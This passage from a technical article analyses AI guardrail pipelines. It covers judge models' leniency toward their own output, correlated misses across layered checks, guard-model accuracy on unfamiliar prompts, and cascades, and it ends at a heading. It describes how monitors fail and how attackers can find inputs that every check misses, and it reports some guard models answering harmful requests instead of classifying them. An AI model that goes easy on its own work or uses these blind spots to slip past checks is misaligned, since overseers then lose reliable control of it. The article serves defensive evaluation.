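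Special markers tell the model which parts of a conversation it wrote, which makes the conversation's structure harder to ignore. Tsui found some evidence that these markers matter in themselves. He compared the internal activity of two small models when an error was in the user's message and when the error was in their own reply. When he shifted the activity towards the pattern for a user's message, the models corrected more of their own errors, although the words in the conversation stayed the same.

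Position can't fully explain self-attribution bias, because the bias was usually much weaker when Khullar and colleagues put another model's patch in the judge's earlier reply. This result also counts against a suggestion from an online discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias* that the judge may be lenient partly because the text appears in the conversation twice. Another model's patch would also appear twice. The bias seems to depend on both the model having written the work and the conversation presenting it as the model's own, but nobody has yet identified the mechanism.

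Khullar and colleagues also varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned before it rated harmful code, and found no consistent change in the bias. This suggests that reasoning models can still be lenient with their own output, even though they had almost no self-correction blind spot.

### Why tests on fixed examples miss the problem

Developers often test a judge off-policy, using saved answers from people or other models. An on-policy test uses answers the judge has just produced itself, as in a self-grading pipeline.

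For code correctness, Khullar and colleagues' off-policy test gave an AUROC of 0.99 in both the same-turn and later-turn formats. A developer who saw only that result would conclude that these formats worked as well as a fresh context. The off-policy and on-policy results aren't perfectly comparable, because Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge in the off-policy test and GPT-5 in the on-policy one. But GPT-5 also scored 0.99 on its own code in a fresh context, so a lack of skill doesn't explain its lower scores in the other formats. When the researchers paired many judge models with many author models, the largest shifts also occurred mostly when a model judged its own output.

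An off-policy test can even suggest the opposite bias. When the researchers presented fixed essays as the judge's own work, seven of the ten models rated them as more harmful on average. However, off-policy tests did reveal leniency in some of the computer-use tasks.

The wrong test also leads to the wrong threshold. Suppose a developer tries a judge on 100 faulty patches by another model, with these results:

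| Rating in the test | Faulty patches | Blocked if the minimum is 6? | Rating in service, if 2 points higher | Blocked in service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or lower | 60 | Yes | 5 or lower | Yes |
| 4 or 5 | 35 | Yes | 6 or 7 | No |
| 6 or higher | 5 | No | 8 or higher | No |

The developer expects a miss rate of 5% and gets 40%. Raising the minimum to 8 would block more working patches, because GPT-5's ratings of those rose less than its ratings of faulty ones. If the judge had rated working patches two points higher as well, the developer could raise the minimum without blocking more of them.

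To set the threshold properly, the developer needs labelled examples of the pipeline's own recent output, graded in the format the pipeline uses. Upgrading the main model turns the old examples into an off-policy test, because the new model didn't write them.

### Judging in a fresh context

The simplest remedy is to ask for the verdict in a fresh context. If the judge needs the earlier exchange, the program can paste it into the user's message as material to examine. *LLM Self Defense* worked this way, which may be one reason its judges showed so little favouritism.

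Using a fresh judge takes some extra computation. A follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse the stored work on earlier tokens, called the KV cache, but a new conversation starts from the beginning. Suppose an agent's session has reached 40,000 tokens. A 100-token question at the end adds only 100 tokens to process. A fresh judge that needs just the request and the patch might have to process 2,000, while one that needs the whole session has to process all 40,000 again. For the shop's short replies, the extra computation is very small.

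The researchers also compared harmfulness ratings in fresh contexts, where nothing in the format suggested who had taken the action, and found very little sign that judges favoured their own actions. This is good evidence for the remedy, at least for judges that score one action at a time.

A more direct test of the remedy had mixed results. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions:

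| Review | Errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| New session, with only the text | 27.1% | 28.6 |
| New session, with the text and the original request | 21.8% | 23.8 |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 27.1 |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.7 |

Reviewing in a new session was clearly better than a second review in the same session, but its advantage over a single same-session review could easily be due to chance. Song originally reported a clear advantage over the single review too, but withdrew that claim after excluding a run whose records could not be verified. The test was also partly off-policy because the errors were planted, so it may underestimate how much a fresh context helps with a model's own mistakes. The model missed more than 70% of the errors in every format.

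In methods such as Self-Guard, a model is trained to tag its own answer with a verdict in the same turn. A developer would therefore need an on-policy test, which uses answers the model generated itself, to find out whether this training counteracts the model's leniency toward its own output.

### When a model is right to prefer its own answer

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this using mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions with checkable answers. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The models that did best on a subject were generally also the best judges of it.

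Much of the self-preference was justified. On maths problems where one answer was right and the other wrong, Qwen2.5-72B was correct about 97% of the time when it preferred its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still preferred it 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong. Imagine 100 such problems, of which a model gets 95 right. It prefers its own answer in 90 of the 95 cases where it is right and in four of the five where it is wrong. Its self-preference is justified in 90 of 94 cases, or 96%, yet it also prefers 80% of its own wrong answers. This model is a good judge for choosing the better of two answers, but a post-check is meant to catch bad answers, so the 80% matters more there.

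The models were less likely to defend a wrong answer when they reasoned before giving a verdict, and models trained for long reasoning did best. This is another difference from self-attribution bias. So a developer who grades in a fresh context still has good reason to let the judge reason first.

Chen and colleagues' judges read both answers in a new prompt with no authors named, so a fresh context did not prevent the 86%. A model that made a mistake while solving a problem may accept the same mistake when it reads the solution. Tsui measured how often this happens with errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When he presented those errors as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Presenting text in a new prompt or as a user's helps a model use knowledge it already has, but doesn't supply knowledge it lacks. A different model might supply that knowledge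 if it doesn't make the same mistakes.

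## Whether the protection of several checks multiplies

The usual argument for adding checks is that their miss rates multiply. If the shop's pre-check misses 10% of harmful requests and its post-check misses 10% of those that reach it, only 1% get past both. A third check of the same quality would reduce that to 0.1%. Engineers call this layering defence in depth.

The protection of several checks multiplies only if three conditions hold. The developer must know each check's error rates, and those rates must be the same in service as in testing. The checks' errors must be independent, so that a miss by the pre-check does not make a miss by the post-check more likely. The text under review must not be able to bias the check's result in its favor, because a check has no fixed miss rate on requests that can do this.

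### Blocking on either flag or on both

A pipeline with a pre-check and a post-check usually blocks an exchange if either check flags it. A developer can also run two checks on the same material and block only when both flag it. To compare the two rules, suppose that the premises hold and that each check misses 10% of harmful items and flags 2% of harmless ones.

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful items and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If one flag is enough to block an item, the pipeline misses only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmful items, but it blocks 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 3.96% of harmless ones. If blocking takes two flags, the pipeline misses 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of harmful items, but it blocks only 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of harmless ones.

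Under the either-flag rule, adding checks reduces misses but increases false alarms. Ten such checks would block 18% of harmless items and, in theory, let through one harmful item in ten billion. A miss rate that low is a good reason to doubt the premises of the calculation.

The rule also affects how many blocks are correct. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a check catches 90% of harmful requests with a false alarm rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 90 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags are right. The table adds an identical, independent check:

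| Rule | Harmful requests blocked (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked (of 99,900) | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Block if either of two flags | 99 | 1,988 | 5% |
| Block only if both flag | 81 | 10 | 89% |

With the either-flag rule, the second check stops nine more harmful requests and 989 more harmless ones. Whether the check is worth adding depends on how much harm a missed request would do.

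The share of flags that are right also depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), researchers judged 27 of 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky unsafe. At that base rate, about 71% of the single check's flags would be right, compared with 8% in the example above.

### Error rates outside the test set

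The 10% miss rate in the argument is too low for some widely used guard models. In tests reported in *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderators, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Even if their errors were independent, the two together would miss about 17%. Karne's experiment showed that miss rates can also change greatly with the wording of the requests.

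A measured rate also depends on who labelled the test items. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes most of its smaller model's apparent misses to labelling errors in the benchmarks. Correcting the labels reduced the model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1% and its false alarm rate from 4.3% to 3.2%. Multiplying miss rates magnifies this uncertainty. Two independent checks would together miss about 0.9% of harmful requests if each missed 9.5%, but about 0.1% if each missed 3.1%.

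Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a set of 174 fixed rules and four language models acting as judges on the same 1,119 labelled actions that an agent might propose, such as running a command. The rules missed about 6% of the harmful actions in each of two collections that their developers had used to improve them, and 52.9% in a third collection, which covered cloud systems and other subjects that the rules did not target.

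A judge's measured miss rate can change even when the test items stay the same. One judge, GPT-5.5, sometimes asked for human review instead of choosing to allow or block. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those requests counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. The second figure is the right one for a pipeline with no human reviewer. In 50 of 112 batches, another judge's calls went to a different model version from the one Yang had requested. A developer who tests one version and unknowingly runs another doesn't know the error rate of the version in use.

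### The formula for correlated misses

Even with accurate error rates, a developer can't calculate how often two checks will miss the same item without knowing how far their misses coincide. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two miss rates, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and, for checks with equal miss rates, 1 if they always miss the same items. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that follows directly from the definition of correlation:

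joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

The first term multiplies the two miss rates, and the second corrects for misses that coincide. If each check misses 10% of harmful items, the first term is 1% and the square root is 9%. A correlation of 0.5 adds half of that, so the joint miss rate is 5.5% instead of 1%. The second check then catches 45% of what the first one missed, although it catches 90% of harmful items when tested alone.

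False alarms follow the same formula. If their correlation is also 0.5, the two checks from the first example behave as follows:

| Rule | Harmful items missed: independent → correlated | Harmless items blocked: independent → correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Block if either flags | 1% → 5.5% | 3.96% → 2.98% |
| Block only if both flag | 19% → 14.5% | 0.04% → 1.02% |

The more the two checks' errors correlate, the closer both rules come to the performance of a single check, with 10% misses and 2% false alarms. At a correlation of 1, the second check changes nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes this point about safety techniques in general, and argues that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails more often if its failures overlap less with those of the others.

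The formula supports that advice up to a point. Suppose the shop already has a check that misses 10%. Adding a second check that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.4, would leave a joint miss rate of 4.6%. A less accurate check that misses 30% independently would leave only 3%, but one that misses 50% independently would leave 5%, which is worse than the correlated check.

### NVIDIA's test of one check and then two

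Rebedea and colleagues tested NeMo Guardrails on 100 harmful and 100 helpful prompts. Besides gpt-3.5-turbo, they used text-davinci-003, an older model that refused far fewer harmful prompts on its own. With that model they also reported results for the pre-check without the post-check:

| Arrangement | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 24% | 0% |
| Pre-check only | 87% | 3% |
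| Pre-check and post-check | 97% | 5% |

The pre-check missed 13 harmful prompts, and the post-check stopped 10 of them. It also blocked two additional helpful prompts. These results are good evidence that the post-check was useful for this model and these prompts.

These results are weak evidence of how useful the post-check is. It missed 3 of the 13 harmful items that reached it, or 23%, but with so few items the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 54%. The whole pipeline missed 3 of 100, with an interval of about 0.6% to 8.5%. The change in false alarms comes from two prompts.

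The test also can't show whether the checks' errors were independent. We would need the post-check's miss rate on all the harmful items, including those the pre-check blocked, but Rebedea and colleagues don't report it. If that rate were 10%, independent errors would leave an average of 1.3 misses among the 13 items, but three or more would still happen by chance about one time in seven. The result would then fit either independent or moderately correlated errors.

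The main model also provides protection in this test, because it refuses some prompts that the pre-check passes. Together, the two checks raised the number of blocked harmful prompts by 73 with text-davinci-003, but by only about six with gpt-3.5-turbo, which blocked 93 on its own. A developer can't assume that the benefit measured with one main model will hold for another.

### Why two checks miss the same item

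OpenAI's 2023 tutorial warns that guardrails built on language models "have the same vulnerabilities as your base LLM call itself" and suggests adding fixed rules or more traditional classifiers.

The closest connection is shared weights. If one model makes all three calls and doesn't recognise a slang name for a drug, it may pass the request, answer it and approve the answer. A fresh context can make a model less lenient towards its own output, but the model still won't recognise the word. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the same problem in software that AI models write, defend and test. If all three models have the same origin, the first can introduce a flaw that the second overlooks and the third never tests for.

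Using another company's model avoids shared weights but not all shared training data. Developers collect much of their data from the same public internet, so their models can pick up the same misconceptions and gaps.

Checks can also share a policy. Suppose the shop's written policy forbids refunds after 14 days but doesn't mention store credit, and the main model offers a customer store credit after 30 days. Two unrelated models that check the offer against this policy will probably both approve it. Their verdicts are correct according to the policy, so the shop has to correct the policy, and a more accurate model wouldn't help.

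The same hostile text can also reach several checks. An exchange check reads the request that the pre-check passed, including any words that caused the pre-check to pass it. Brown and colleagues exploited this kind of overlap in their attacks on Vicuna and its judge.

Finally, checks may run on the same service. Suppose each of two checks is down 1% of the time and fails open. If the outages are independent, both checks are down 0.01% of the time. If both depend on one provider, they may both be down 1% of the time, while a main model hosted elsewhere continues to answer.

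### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. A computer would run all the versions and use the result most of them produced. This method, called N-version programming, also assumes that separately made components fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases and compared the results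 with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, while independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126. One program from California failed on 97 cases, and one from Virginia failed on 94 of those.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that they could compare two angles by comparing their cosines, which works in exact arithmetic but not always with a computer's limited precision. Others forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. The students had made these mistakes separately, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused them.

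They suggested that some parts of a problem are difficult for everybody, and that ordinary testing catches one-off slips more easily than common misconceptions, so the faults that remain tend to be shared. If the same is true of guardrails, a developer who improves each check separately may mainly be removing errors that another check would have caught.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had noted in the original paper that they tested only one small problem, and they did not conclude that separate versions were useless. Their counts imply that a second program brought a large benefit. The average program failed on about 700 of the million cases, while the average pair failed together on about 13. If failures had been independent, the average pair would have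 failed together on less than one case, so multiplying the failure rates would have overstated the benefit more than thirtyfold.

### Shared mistakes across language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes in the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. They took every pair of models, found the questions that both had got wrong, and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer:

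| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Agreement was higher between models from the same company and, on the Hugging Face leaderboard, between models with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for those similarities.

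These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong at once, so a developer can't put them into the formula as correlations. The measure would be useless for yes-or-no checks, because two checks that miss the same harmful request have necessarily returned the same wrong verdict. The study is good evidence that models from different companies have learned similar misconceptions, but it doesn't measure how often two guardrails will miss the same request.

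Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy, and counts different wrong answers as disagreement. Among 130 models, the mistakes of the more capable ones were more alike, even in comparisons between models from different developers.

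They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. The Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% against 41%. A judge is less likely to notice a mistake it would have made itself, so replacing self-grading with grading by a similar model may bring little improvement.

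### Pairs and panels of judges

Yang's experiment comes closest to testing the multiplication argument itself, because it counts the harmful actions that two checks both missed. Of the 1,119 actions, 560 should have been blocked. The table gives the results for two Claude models and for the fixed rules paired with one of them:

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses found |
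|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |
| Fixed rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |

The miss rates of the two language models imply a correlation of about 0.43 between their misses, close to the 0.5 in the invented example. Replacing one of the models with the rules cut the number of actions that both checks missed to a quarter of what it had been, although the rules alone missed more actions than the model they replaced.

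Yang found no clear sign of correlation between the errors of the rules and those of any of the four judges, but seven joint misses were too few to establish independence. The rules also have to suit the material. On the third collection, they missed more than half of the harmful actions, so they could stop only about half of what a judge let through, even if their errors were independent of the judge's.

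Improving one check can leave a pipeline's overall miss rate unchanged. In one case, an extra pack of rules for cloud systems reduced the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting requests for human review as misses. But the extra rules stopped none of the actions that had got past any group of three judges, so a developer testing the rules alone would have seen an improvement that made no difference to a pipeline with those judges.

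Choosing judges from different companies helped little in Yang's experiment. Gorbett and colleagues found something similar with 15 open models that judged whether statements were true. When the researchers read verdicts from the models' internal activity, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But pairing models from different families only reduced the share of false statements that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the verdicts, it didn't reduce the share at all.

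The formula implies that independence matters more when the individual checks are more accurate. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' ordinary text verdicts, pairs accepted 13.3% of false statements on average. The formula's first term, which depends only on the models' error rates, accounted for 9.3 percentage points of that, and correlation accounted for the other 4. Removing the correlation between checks this inaccurate would therefore leave most of the joint misses. But if two checks each miss 10% and have a correlation of 0.5, most of their joint misses come from correlation.

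Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, such as whether one followed from the other. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much information as *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*] independent judges. The average correlation here was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

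The sentence pairs were often ambiguous, and the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the majority. Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall, while Yang attributed between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on the calculation. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and Yang by how many other checks failed on the same action. Kohli's measure would not count an item as difficult if it was hard only for language models.

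With three or more checks, the correlations between pairs aren't enough to predict the joint miss rate. Suppose three checks each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, and every pair misses 10 in common. Each correlation is then zero, but if every pair misses the same 10 requests, all three checks miss 10, instead of the one that multiplication predicts. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similar gap. All 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, compared with about 2% predicted from their pairwise correlations. Seventeen is a small number, and maths problems aren't harmful requests, but a developer with three checks has reason to count the requests that all three miss.

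An adversary searches for the requests that every check misses, so correlations measured on average traffic understate the risk from a determined attacker.

### Measuring joint misses

A developer can't find joint misses in the log of flagged requests, because no check flagged them. Somebody has to read a sample of the requests that the pipeline passed, and the sample has to be large if harm is rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and 1% of harmful requests get past every check, the pipeline lets through one harmful request in every 100,000. A reviewer would have to read about a million requests to find ten of them.

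Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, raised a more extreme version of this difficulty in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software whose failure rate has to be extremely low. Most guardrails have a much less demanding target, so a developer can learn a good deal by running both checks on a collection of known harmful requests, including those the pre-check would normally have stopped. The developer can then compare the rate of joint misses with the product of the two miss rates. With 1,000 harmful requests and two checks that each miss 10%, independence predicts about 10 joint misses and a correlation of 0.5 predicts about 55, a difference that is easy to see. The result applies only to requests like those in the collection.

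Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They gave two models pairs of opposite statements, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger, and asked about each one separately. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. For text verdicts, this method detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes. It can't detect cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

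## Separate guard models, probes and cascades

If the shop replaces its self-grading calls with a guard model, a different model checks the draft from the one that wrote it, so self-attribution bias can't affect the verdict. The guard model's developer has also trained it for this one job. But the shop has to host another model and apply a policy that somebody else wrote. That policy may cover weapons and hate speech in detail but have no category for a reply that promises 30-day returns.

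### How a guard model reaches a verdict

A guard model can write its verdict as a label. Qwen3Guard-Gen, the version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete texts, receives a list of categories, the conversation and a required output format. It writes "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", along with the category of harm. When judging an answer, it also writes whether the answer is a refusal. A parser then turns this text into a decision.

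Google's guard model, ShieldGemma, answers a yes-or-no question about whether a text breaks a guideline. The program doesn't need to wait for a written answer. It can read the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the next word and calculate

score = *P*(yes) ÷ [*P*(yes) + *P*(no)].

If "yes" has a probability of 0.24 and "no" has 0.56, the score is 0.30. The model would probably have written "no", but a program with a threshold of 0.25 would flag the text. With a score, the developer doesn't need a parser and can adjust the threshold.

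If the score were the true probability *p* that a text is harmful, the developer could calculate the best threshold from how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is *c* times as bad, passing the text has an expected loss of *p* × *c*, and blocking it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. Blocking is therefore better when *p* is above 1 ÷ (1 + *c*), which is 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad. Models' scores are often not true probabilities, so the developer still has to test the threshold on labelled examples.

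HaloGuard, the 2026 guard model that reads only requests, chooses among 75 labels, each combining a verdict with a policy category. The program takes the most probable label, reduces it to safe or unsafe, and keeps the category and the model's confidence. *HaloGuard 1.0* suggests using both to route requests, for example by blocking a clear case of cyber abuse but sending a doubtful request for professional advice to a person. But the most probable label doesn't always match the more probable verdict. If one safe label has a probability of 40% and four unsafe labels have 15% each, the program passes the request as safe even though the unsafe labels total 60%.

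The policies behind these verdicts differ as much as the methods:

- Qwen3Guard has nine categories, including copyright violation and false information about governments. One of them, jailbreaks, applies only to requests.
- HaloGuard has 46 written policies. Of these, 29 describe harmful content and 17 describe ordinary content, such as programming and creative writing, that the model should pass. Its developers divided them into 2,940 subcategories to generate training examples.
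- ShieldGemma takes a guideline with each request, but Google advertises it for only four categories of harm. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes a test that gave it a broader guideline, which made its task harder.

The shop could give ShieldGemma a guideline about returns, but Google didn't train it for that, so the shop would have to measure how well it worked.

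Differences in policy also complicate published scores. The Qwen Team reports an average F1 of 90.0 for its largest model on seven sets of requests. That average uses whichever treatment of controversial texts works better on each set, but a developer has to choose one treatment before seeing the traffic. The average is 86.2 if controversial texts always count as unsafe and 86.3 if they always count as safe. An older guard model, PolyGuard, averages 87.0 on the same sets, so the newer model's lead depends on choosing the better treatment for each set.

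### Guard models on unfamiliar prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Accuracy fell on the new prompts, in some cases severely:

| Guard model | Accuracy: public → new | Harmful prompts caught: public → new |
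|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91% → 34% | 90–91% → 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87% → 41% | 84–85% → 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56% → 50% | 49–51% → 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51% → 25% | 21–22% → 19–27% |

The last column is calculated from Young's totals, and its ranges cover every possible result on the ten harmless prompts in the new set. More than a third of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guard model that passed nearly everything would be much less accurate on the new set without becoming any less capable. This explains Llama Guard's drop but not that of Qwen3Guard, which went from catching nine in ten harmful prompts to about one in three.

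Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how well they generalise, and Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop between the two sets of prompts. But it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set. It explicitly allowed 12.5%, so more than a third got neither verdict, probably because the program couldn't read the reply. A pipeline that failed closed, blocking prompts that got no verdict, would have blocked about 87% of the harmful prompts and 34% of the harmless ones.

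Some of the unreadable replies answered the request instead of classifying it. This happened in 13.6% of cases with NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety 8B and 11.1% with Granite Guardian 3.2, and the answers included material that the guard models were supposed to block. Young found these cases with an automatic search for long, conversational replies and checked a sample by hand. In most pipelines the user never sees what a guard model writes, but if the parser treats an unreadable reply as safe, the harmful request goes on to the main model. A program that reads only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" can't produce such an answer, though its score may still be wrong.

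The new prompts are a small sample, and a single author wrote them for a study of guard models' weaknesses, so the size of the drop may not apply to other attacks. The test cannot distinguish guard models that saw the public prompts in training from those that only learned their style. But Karne's comparison of blunt and indirect wording also shows how much detection can depend on familiar phrasing.

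Ordinary test methods hide this problem. Developers usually combine several collections of prompts, train on part of the mixture and test on the rest. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared this with holding out a whole collection at a time. It used 18 collections with about 105,000 prompts to test probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with the ordinary split and 0.912 on held-out collections, so the probe put 88 pairs in 1,000 in the wrong order instead of 4. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

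The classifiers seem to have partly learned to recognise which collection a prompt came from. Some collections contain only attacks and others only harmless text, such as office emails, so a classifier can get the right answer from the formatting. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, because Fomin also found a 12.5-point gap on collections that mix harmful and harmless prompts. Several standard remedies, including rebalancing the training data, failed to close the gap.

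To guard against this, HaloGuard's developers imitated the style of real prompts in both harmful and harmless examples, and took that style only from the training portions of public benchmarks. Fomin's results suggest that excluding the test portions isn't enough, since a benchmark's training and test portions tend to look alike. If the seven benchmarks used to evaluate HaloGuard include any that its developers imitated, its 9.5% miss rate may be too low an estimate for other traffic.

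### Guard models and prompted general models

A shop can also give its policy to a separate general model. The prompted model can apply a rule about returns immediately, whereas most guard models would need new training. On general harms, neither kind is consistently more accurate. In Brown and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 resisted attacks better than the guard model that Meta had made from it. Larger models aren't always more accurate either. HaloGuard's version with 0.8 billion parameters had a higher average F1 than guard models with up to 27 billion.

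Guard models and general models are difficult to compare fairly. Artificial Analysis, working with NVIDIA, ran guard models and two general models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same 7,232 requests. Each guard model used its own documented format, while the general models received a short instruction to return a safe or unsafe label. The benchmarks had their own definitions of harm, so a model could lose points for correctly applying a different policy. The test also covered only requests, so a developer choosing a post-check would still need results on answers.

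A language model does roughly two calculations per parameter for each token, so a guard model with 0.8 billion parameters needs about 1/34 of the computation that a 27-billion-parameter judge needs to read the same text. A judge that reasons before giving its verdict may also write hundreds of tokens, which adds delay, while a guard model writes a few or none.

In autumn 2026, several companies released decision models, which answer a developer's questions with probabilities instead of generated text. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) lists products from TypeSafe, Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI. The probabilities work like ShieldGemma's score, but developers can ask any question, so the shop could ask whether a draft promises a return after 14 days. TypeSafe's Jev typically takes 70 to 500 milliseconds and costs $0.042 per million input tokens, according to company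 figures in *Jev offers a cheaper way to make AI decisions* (Witteveen, 2026). At that price, a million checks of 500 tokens each would cost $21.

Red Hat's *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares Jev with the company's own guardrails on performance, cost and latency. Developers who use decision models still have to choose a threshold. Saha warns that many use the default of 0.50 without checking it, which is right only if the probabilities are accurate and a miss is exactly as bad as a false alarm.

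Much simpler classifiers are cheaper still. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that count words and short character strings and run on an ordinary processor. Two small guard models that needed a graphics processor cost 45 and 80 times as much per request as one of these classifiers. The best simple classifier came within one F1 point of the more expensive guard model on attacks from familiar collections, but every simple classifier scored below 43 on attacks from unfamiliar ones.

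### How a cascade saves computation

A cascade runs a check that needs little compute on everything, and a check that needs more compute only on what the first one flags. The first check doesn't refuse anything, so it can have a high false alarm rate without annoying users. In OpenAI's version, a fast classifier only determines whether a text is about biology, and a slower one examines the texts that are.

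Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade of two exchange classifiers to reduce the cost of the single exchange classifier. The cheap classifier cost a third as much to run as the costly one and escalated about 10% of traffic. If running the costly classifier on one exchange costs 1 unit, the cascade costs

1/3 + 10% × 1 ≈ 0.43 units per exchange.

The first-stage classifier accounts for 77% of the cascade's computation because it reads everything. The complete system needed 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier, but a threefold reduction came from making the second-stage classifier more efficient. Cascading the two classifiers cut the remaining computation by a little under half.

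A cascade blocks an item only if both checks find it suspicious, so it has the disadvantage of that rule as well as the low false alarm rate. Let *m*₁ be the share of harmful items that the cheap check fails to escalate, and *m*₂ the share of escalated harmful items that the costly check misses. The cascade's miss rate is

*m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂.

The cascade's total miss rate can't be lower than *m*₁, the miss rate of the first classifier, however good the more compute-intensive second check is. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of known attacks.

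Other cascades escalate an item when a lightweight first check is uncertain. This works only if the check is uncertain about the items it gets wrong. Majhi and colleagues found that their simple classifiers confidently passed 72% of attacks from unfamiliar collections. The classifiers had learned to rely on words from their training data, and the new attacks contained few of those words. Even a perfect second check would have missed the attacks they passed, because it would never have received them. Sending 20% of the unfamiliar prompts to a small neural model raised the pipeline's F1 only from 43.5 to 57.3.

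This weakness is hard to find in a product's logs, where an item passed confidently but wrongly looks the same as one passed correctly. A developer can look for it by also sending a random sample of passed items to the more compute-intensive check.

### Anthropic's production system

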